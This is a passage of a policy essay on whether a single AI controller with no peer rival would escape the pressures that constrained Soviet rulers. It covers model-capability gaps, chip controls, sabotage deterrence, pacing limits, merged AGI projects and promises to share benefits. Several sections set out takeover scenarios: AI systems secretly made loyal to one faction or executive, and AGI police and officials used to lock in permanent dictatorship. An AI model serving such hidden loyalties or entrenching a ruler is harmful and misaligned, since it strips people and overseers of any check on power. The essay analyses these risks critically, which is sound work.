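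| Model on 3 December 2026 | Developer | Score | Days behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | Anthropic, US | 368 | 0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Moonshot, China | 337 | 93 |
| Ergo (open) | Amazon, US | 323 | 177 |

In Davidson's argument, a three-month lead would bring hardly any lasting economic advantage unless AI research first sped up, as in the example of the two companies. The best American companies are also close to one another. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that when Moonshot launched the model in October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave 58 points to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 55 to Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 53 each to the leading models from OpenAI and Google.

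The true gap is probably wider than three months. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Developers can also tune a model, deliberately or not, to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies could widen the gap by training their models continuously on user feedback, most of which the developer of a downloadable model never sees.

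American policy may widen the gap with China. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres because they could not import the best ones. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, 2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

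By Raschka's measure, an open model falls another day behind every day until its successor arrives. A company whose new models are two months behind at release would be up to eight months behind between releases if it released one every six months, and up to fourteen months behind if it released one every year. A lag that long would be a serious handicap if AI research were speeding up, though China could still recover with chips of its own. Soviet engineers copied IBM's computers despite Western export controls, but the copies arrived years late.

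### Missiles and sabotage

Davidson uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough for complete world domination. The most direct way to use such a lead would be to disable rivals by force, and nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to that.

Suppose a rival has 500 nuclear warheads. The leader's AI finds and destroys 95% of them before launch, and its defences shoot down 80% of the rest. The remaining five could destroy five cities. The attack would have to work almost perfectly the first time, without a realistic rehearsal. Better AI might eventually find hidden submarines and guide interceptors well enough, but the rival could respond with decoys and other countermeasures, as Soviet engineers planned to do against SDI.

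A nuclear state with 1% of world output could remain a peer rival in one respect, because it could still credibly threaten the leader. North Korea does this now with a tiny economy. Such a rival might do little to constrain how the controller governs at home. It also could not easily use its missiles to stop the leader's economy from growing, since few governments would risk annihilation to keep another country from getting rich.

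Sabotage is a more believable response. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) argues that if one state made an aggressive bid for sole control of the most powerful AI, its rivals would damage the project before it succeeded. They could start with covert cyberattacks to ruin training runs and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. Knowing this, each state would refrain from making such a bid, much as nuclear powers refrain from attacking one another. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction and says it already roughly describes the situation of the great powers. It recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill few people.

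For this to work, rivals must notice the danger in time, be able to do enough damage and be willing to risk war. The first condition seems the least likely to hold, because a training run that uses better algorithms looks the same from a satellite as one that does not.

A burst of progress in AI software might be over before a foreign government understood it. Governments also misjudge what they do see, and arms makers can profit from the alarm, as Soviet ones did over the US Strategic Defense Initiative. A state that wrongly believed its rival was about to pull far ahead might start a war to prevent it.

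Publishing figures on progress would make such mistakes less likely. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Pachocki admitted that releasing OpenAI's losses gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but he thought the need for shared safety measures was more important.

### Speed limits and a single project

Pachocki wants AI companies to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Anthropic's chief science officer offered to collaborate on shared measures but saw drawbacks (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica cites GPT-4o and its successor o3, which had about the same loss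 but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability.

If all the leading AI companies kept to the same limit on pre-training perplexity, they would tend to stay level, so each would still have rivals. But a company could obey the limit while secretly improving its methods, then leap ahead when the limit was loosened. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider such a limit worthwhile but easy to game, and prefer other ways of slowing AI development.

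Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models, while warning that not building AI at all might leave it to authoritarian powers. He then promised in November that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on improving later models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly small. If six more generations of models followed once AI began to improve itself, as he supposes, the delays would add up to 84 days. That is less than Anthropic's current lead over Moonshot, so the promise would do little to help rivals catch up.

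None of these proposals would leave only one project. Nor would the voluntary accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A merger that removed all peers would have to include China, and The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump rejected even cooperation on safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping.

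If governments eventually built one joint project, its members could still watch and restrain one another. But if one faction secretly made the project's AI systems loyal to itself, it would control the only advanced AI in the world, and the other members would have given up the separate projects they might have used to resist.

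## Would a controller without a peer rival escape this discipline?

Suppose that an AI controller did end up with no rival strong enough to threaten it. The argument that it would then escape the pressure that Soviet leaders faced has three premises:

1. Foreign rivals gave Soviet rulers a penalty for falling behind, a measure of their own failure, a source of methods to copy, and an example of a better life that their subjects and successors could see.
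2. A controller without a peer rival would face none of these.
3. Nothing else would put equal pressure on the controller.

Soviet history supports the first premise much better for weapons and computers than for the treatment of ordinary people. The other two premises concern a kind of state that has never existed, so we can test them only by reasoning and partial comparisons.

### What would remain of each pressure

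The penalty for falling behind would mostly disappear. Soviet leaders could lose allies, influence or a war to the West, but a controller with no peer would not face that risk. Epidemics, floods and its own faulty AI systems could still do great harm, so it would need to stay competent in some fields. But it could run a wasteful economy for a very long time without suffering for it.

The controller would also lack a foreign benchmark like the one American output gave the Soviet party. It could instead compare this year's output with last year's, or let several provinces try different policies. AI might also estimate what the economy would have produced under other rules. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* predicts that advanced AI will forecast far better than people can, so rulers would be less likely to lose power by mistake. This would not necessarily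 help their subjects, because a ruler could use forecasts both to spot a failing farm policy and to estimate how long people would put up with it.

Having nobody to copy might matter least. A sole controller could not wait for a company like IBM to take risks and then copy what worked, so it would have to go through all the failures itself. But AI systems that do research could run many experiments at once, and the controller would have no rival to catch up with. Slow progress would leave it less wealthy but would not endanger it.

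The example of a better life could survive without a peer rival, because a country can be attractive without being strong, as Gorbachev's closeness to Spain's prime minister suggests. A controller might dominate the world militarily and still leave Norway and Uruguay alone, and people elsewhere would know how Norwegians lived. The second premise is therefore too strong. The discipline on a controller would depend on which other countries exist and how they are governed.

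| Outside the controller's territory | Penalty for falling behind | Methods to copy | Example of a freer life |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strong, free rival | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A strong dictatorship | Yes | Some | No |
| Only weak, free countries | Little | Some | Yes, if the controller tolerates them |
| No independent country | No | No | Only in memory and books |

### The problem of successors

In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan gives the fullest argument that this example matters. He thinks Gorbachev's generation was not ruthless enough to keep power. Caplan calls a government totalitarian if it tries to remake how people think and live, as Stalin's and Mao's did. Authoritarian governments are less ambitious and have usually lasted longer.

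Caplan points out that nobody overthrew Stalin or Mao while millions of people starved. Change came after the two rulers died, because new leaders refused to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. He thinks they refused mainly because they could see richer and happier countries. Top officials were especially likely to see the outside world for themselves, so the people who lost faith were often those in line to rule.

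A regime could protect its future leaders from doubt by cutting itself off from other countries, as communist Albania did. But it would then learn little from them and might fall so far behind that foreign powers could remove it at little risk. A totalitarian world government would not face this tradeoff. Its officials would have no foreign country to admire, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even make it more secure, since officials can apply a rule against all change more reliably than a rule against dangerous changes.

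This account fits Gorbachev's circle fairly well, especially Aleksandr Yakovlev, who had lived in New York and Canada. It fits Khrushchev less well, because political killing fell sharply after Stalin's death in 1953, six years before Khrushchev first saw the United States. Caplan himself says Khrushchev's turn against Stalinism may have been unforeseeable.

A comment in *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, from an online discussion of Orwell's novel, offers another explanation. A dictator gets rid of everyone who is almost as ruthless as he is, so his eventual successor is bound to be milder. North Korea may be an exception because a ruling family can choose and train a brutal heir. If this is right, successors would tend to moderate even without knowing of a better-run country.

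Caplan also considers a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in Orwell's novel. Each would only have to keep pace with societies as stagnant as itself, and none would make the others look bad. The main danger to their rulers would be a breakaway country that became freer. How peer rivals are governed therefore matters, as well as how many there are. But a rival does not have to be a democracy to set a useful example. One party dominated politics in Singapore, which impressed Deng Xiaoping, and Hong Kong had an unelected British governor. Such places can make the ruler of a poorer country want markets and factories, but they give him no reason to hold free elections.

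In a footnote, Caplan adds that his dilemma hardly troubles authoritarian governments that provide reasonable prosperity, because contact with foreigners only mildly demoralises their people. A controller whose AI systems made its subjects rich could be in the same position. It might not need to hide the rest of the world from them, since living standards elsewhere would not embarrass it.

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within 1,000 years and then last at least 1,000 years.

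| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| No condition | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

On these figures, having no other countries multiplies the risk by 250. They are one economist's guesses, as he says. If the risk is at least 0.1% in every case, he must have given a single world state no more than about a 20% chance of appearing in the next thousand years, because a higher chance would push the total risk above 5%. He expected such a state to grow out of peaceful unions like the European one, and doubted that any country could keep an AI breakthrough to itself long enough to dominate the rest. In a 2008 post for Econlib, he wrote that nuclear war was the only danger in the book that gave him pause.

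### Nowhere else to go

Ilya Somin, an American law professor, builds on Caplan's chapter in an essay for the Cato Institute. He argues that governments now compete for investment, trade and skilled workers, which gives them a reason to avoid excessive taxes and bad policies. People who are badly governed can also leave, but under a world government they would have nowhere to go.

Emigration can also press rulers to share, but the Soviet case mostly leaves this out because the Soviet Union kept its borders closed. East Germany's communist rulers built the Berlin Wall to stop people leaving. Emigration might have little effect on an AI controller, though, even with open borders and other countries to move to. A government minds losing engineers because it needs their work and their taxes. If AI systems did the engineering, the controller might be glad to see discontented people go.

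Somin accepts that a world government would probably begin as a democracy, but warns that small yearly risks add up. He supposes a 1% chance each year that it becomes a dictatorship, and puts the risk over a century at 37%. That is actually the approximate chance of avoiding dictatorship for a hundred years (0.99^100), so the risk is about 63%.

How long a dictatorship lasts matters as much as how often one arises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a democracy has a 1% chance each year of becoming a dictatorship, and a dictatorship has a 2% chance each year of becoming a democracy again. In the long run, the country would spend 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or a third, of its time under dictatorship. If the absence of free neighbours cut the yearly chance of returning to democracy to 0.1%, that share would rise to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1), or about 91%.

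The argument depends on how much of that chance of recovery comes from abroad. Somin cites the West's role in the fall of communism in Eastern Europe and the probable influence of Spain and Portugal on Latin America in the 1980s. But many dictatorships have ended mainly because a ruler died, an economy failed or an army changed sides. A dictatorship without neighbours would still face these dangers, unless AI removed them too.

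### Replacing the people who might lose faith

The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours writes in *Stable totalitarianism* that totalitarian regimes have ended through some combination of outside competition, resistance at home and failed succession. AI might help a ruler guard against all three by giving him overwhelming weapons, finding dissenters and people building forbidden technology, and continuing to pursue his goals after his death.

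The most detailed study of how this might work is *AGI and Lock-In* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do most things people can. The philosopher William MacAskill summarises their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A dominant power writes a constitution, however complicated, and trains an AGI to understand it and have the goal of enforcing it. The power then gives that AGI authority over the army and police, which also consist of AI systems, and stores copies of the original AGI in several places. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads an original copy to check that they still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

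Caplan thought that better surveillance would do little to prolong totalitarian rule, because the real danger was secret sceptics inside the party. He imagined future regimes finding them with brain scans or genetic tests. Replacing officials with AI systems would be simpler. MacAskill asks us to imagine that Stalin could have trained AI systems to imitate his personality and replaced every member of the Politburo, the police and the army with them. Yakovlev came back from North America with new ideas about how to run the Soviet Union, but an AI system trained to enforce a fixed constitution need never change its views about how to govern.

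A ruler could do this without dominating the world, since, as MacAskill points out, individual countries could set up such systems within their own borders. If so, AI could remove much of the old discipline while strong rivals still existed. The rivals could still threaten the ruler with defeat, which would keep up the pressure to perform, but they could no longer influence him through his officials' doubts, which is how Western prosperity had much of its effect on Soviet rule. The argument from lost rivals may therefore underrate an earlier danger: that rulers stop needing officials who can change their own minds.

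The scheme's designers would have to know how to give an AGI exactly the goal they intended, which nobody can yet do reliably, and write rules for situations they could not foresee. Even assuming that permanent rule is possible, 80,000 Hours gives a dictator who tried to achieve it only about a 5% chance of success, and it puts the overall risk over roughly the next century below 1%. It says these estimates are low partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. A controller with no peer rivals left would face much weaker resistance, so the estimates are less reassuring about that case.

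*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) makes the opposite prediction, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. It argues that autonomous AI systems can move across borders and break the law, and that police cannot frighten them into obedience. It also argues that automation would leave such states with many redundant and disaffected citizens. The first point casts doubt on whether any ruler could direct AI systems well enough to be an AI controller. The second matters only if disaffected citizens could still threaten a ruler whose soldiers are machines.

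### Would anything else put pressure on the controller?

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model of why rulers block innovation, a ruler who is fully secure at home adopts useful inventions. Caplan expects a world government to avoid all change because he assumes it would still fear losing power. A controller with loyal AI police would be closer to the secure ruler in the model. It might keep the economy growing for decades simply because it wanted more to spend on palaces, science or space travel. Losing its rivals would then harm growth less than the argument suggests.

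A ruler may know about a failure and still not act on it. Caplan notes that people in totalitarian states are afraid to pass on bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. An AI adviser would have no career or family to protect, so it might report more honestly than a Soviet minister, but its owner could also train it to flatter him. Brezhnev knew in 1970 that the economy was in trouble, yet serious reforms began only under Gorbachev, more than fifteen years later. Good information did little until a leader had a strong reason to use it, and a ruler without rivals would have one less reason to do so.

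Fear of revolt is the usual candidate to replace foreign pressure. The economist Ludwig von Mises thought that a dictator who defied the public would fall, so dictatorships and democracies would adopt the same policies if public opinion were the same. Caplan (2007), in *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem*, argues that Mises greatly overestimated how much the threat of revolution restrains dictators. The Soviet record is somewhere between these two views. The party held meat prices down for almost thirty years after the strike at Novocherkassk, but it never offered the strikers a vote. Fear of revolt depends on soldiers who might refuse to shoot and workers whose absence would be noticed, and AI could replace both.

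Memories of life before a controller took over might partly replace a foreign country as a point of comparison. Everyone alive at the takeover would remember how people lived before, and could tell their children. The ruling party in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* rewrites old newspapers to prevent such comparisons, and a government that ran every archive and search engine could do this more thoroughly. Memories also fade as generations pass. Medicine that kept a ruler alive for centuries might slow this by also keeping alive subjects who remembered voting, if he let them have it. However, MacAskill thinks that a future dictator's subjects would probably support him, because most of them would be AI systems designed to do so.

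The controller might also fear rivals that did not exist yet, such as a rebellious province or a faction in its own circle. This fear would give it a reason to keep its weapons and surveillance up to date, and an equally good reason to stop anyone else from learning to build advanced AI, which is what 80,000 Hours expects. Fear of future rivals therefore puts some pressure on the controller to perform well, but is more likely to make it restrict its subjects than share with them. The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, adds that even a power that dominated the Earth would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years. That prospect is too distant to discipline a controller now.

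The lack of a foreign enemy would have one advantage for the controller's subjects. When Caplan posted a summary of his argument on Econlib (2005), a reader named Herb Kahler replied that without an external enemy, a would-be world despot would lack the best excuse for taking extraordinary powers. Stalin's killings did rise and fall with his expectation of war, so a ruler who expected no war might kill far fewer people. But the arrests of 1927 happened even though Poland was no serious military threat. Caplan suggests that fear of environmental disaster could also be used to justify dictatorship. A controller could point to terrorists, engineered diseases or the danger of someone building a second, hostile AI. Some of these dangers would be real, which would make the excuse more convincing.

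The third premise therefore holds better for sharing than for performance. Greed, good forecasting and fear of future rivals could all keep a secure controller fairly efficient. It is harder to find anything that would make it share more with people whose work it did not need and whose anger could not hurt it.

### The dangers of keeping rivals

Rivalry is dangerous even if it restrains rulers. The United States and the Soviet Union spent decades threatening to destroy each other's cities, and Soviet households paid for much of their country's side of the standoff. AI might make rivalry more dangerous by giving an advantage to whoever moves first. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns of states racing to develop AI in destabilising bids for economic and military dominance. Companies that fear losing a race also have less time to check whether their systems are safe.

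A single project could remove some of this hurry. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs the case for merging the Western efforts. A merged project would have no Western rival to race against, and if it worked closely with the US government, it might protect its secrets better. It might also build a large enough lead over China to pause for safety work. *AI centralization and the one ring*, which mostly warns about concentrated power, concedes that separate projects may find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

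Forethought tentatively concludes that merging the American projects would probably do more harm than good. China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal American work, which could speed up the race that matters most. A merger would also remove the benefits of competition among companies. Companies examine one another's systems for faults, publish safety research to look responsible, and sell their best products to the public because a competitor would otherwise take their customers. Their engineers can also tell if another company is secretly building AI systems loyal to its chief executive.

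A single project could copy some of these checks. The government could let many firms adapt and sell the project's models, limit its lobbying and require it to publish its risk assessments. Forethought objects that such rules would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to abandon. A company that stops selling good products loses money at once, whoever is in government, whereas a project that breaks its own rules suffers only if somebody else can punish it.

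Racing does not reliably preserve rivals either, because someone may win. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that an American race to superintelligence would be fast, secret and closed to public debate, and that liberal democracy would be unlikely to survive even an American victory. A system that gave the United States a decisive advantage over other countries would also give whoever controlled it an advantage over other Americans. If so, having several projects instead of one may only delay the point at which one controller has no rivals.

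Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) proposes a compromise for governing the first AGI project, which might become a world government in practice. A coalition of democracies would run the project under a temporary agreement and have to renegotiate it after some years. Each country's share of the votes would be fixed, so none could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. Votes would be weighted, because equal votes would give about a hundred of the smaller countries each at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. If one member government turned authoritarian, the others could oppose it.

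This plan is meant to preserve rivalry within a single project. Members would watch one another much as separate states do, but would have no separate AI programmes to rush. Whether the plan works depends on what a member could do if the others ignored its vote. A country that supplied essential chip-making equipment, or held one of several keys needed to run the system, could stop the project, while one with only a board seat would have to rely on the others to keep their word. The coalition would also need real control over its AI systems, since systems secretly loyal to one person would make every vote meaningless.

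The balance depends partly on how bad permanent dictatorship would be. Nobody knows the real risks to within a few points, but suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping several projects adds five percentage points to the risk of a war or accident that destroys civilisation, while merging them adds six points to the risk of permanent dictatorship. Merging is then better only if such a dictatorship would be less than five-sixths as bad as the destruction of civilisation. Caplan suggests that totalitarianism without end might be worse than extinction, which would favour keeping several projects. Someone who expected a mild and prosperous dictatorship could favour merging, given the same risks.

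### What would a promise to share be worth?

A company or government building advanced AI may promise to share the benefits once it has them. Rivalry with the West did little for Soviet households, so such a promise would be weak even if strong rivals remained. Losing the last peer would remove the competitive pressure to keep the promise, but that pressure is only a modest part of what supports it.

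The stronger support comes from what people can withhold, such as their work and taxes. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* that governments have a selfish interest in healthy and contented citizens, who work better, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If AI companies provided nearly all the revenue, governments would lose that interest. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) compares such a government to a rentier state, which lives on income from oil or another resource instead of taxes. It would have less need to make democratic concessions and would lose less by removing civil liberties. This would happen with or without foreign rivals, and it could happen in a democracy.

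*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments should tax AI use now, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It overstates the case by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments have used oil money to give citizens public jobs, free health care and cheap fuel, though little say in politics. In 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of new spending on housing, wages and jobs. Rentier rulers may share a good deal of money when they fear revolt, but an AI controller with nothing to fear from its subjects would lack that motive as well.

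A controller without a rival might still share its wealth, because sharing would cost it little. If AI made the world economy a hundred times larger, 1% of output would equal everything the world produces today, so even slight goodwill could be enough to give everyone a comfortable life. But people would depend on that goodwill continuing, and money would not give them any influence over the controller's decisions. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future United States in which voters are content because they are getting rich. They choose whichever candidate offers "the nicest material sops", while a few oligarchs settle foreign policy and investment among themselves.

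Past promises suggest that it is better to take whatever is on offer early. After Norwegian politicians' fear of revolution faded, they kept the reforms they had enacted but dropped those they had only promised, and nobody could enforce the promises in the Soviet programme of 1961. For AI, this suggests that handing over shares in the company, voting rights or control of computing equipment now is better than pledging to pay dividends later. Even these would be safe only while somebody other than the controller could defend them, because a ruler with all the soldiers can cancel shares.

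The technology that might preserve a dictatorship could also help constrain a controller without a rival. MacAskill suggests that two countries could sign a treaty and build their military and police AI systems to enforce it, so that neither could later break it. A developer might bind itself in the same way, by building an obligation to share into its most powerful systems before they gave it a decisive lead. Outsiders would need enough power to insist on inspecting those systems, and a way to confirm that they contained no hidden loyalties, which current methods cannot guarantee. *AGI and World Government* recommends that the leading coalition give outsiders large benefits and believable guarantees of their independence, because frightened countries might otherwise steal the technology or attack the project. That reason for generosity lasts only while outsiders can still do some damage,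 so they would have to obtain the guarantees while the leader still needed their consent.
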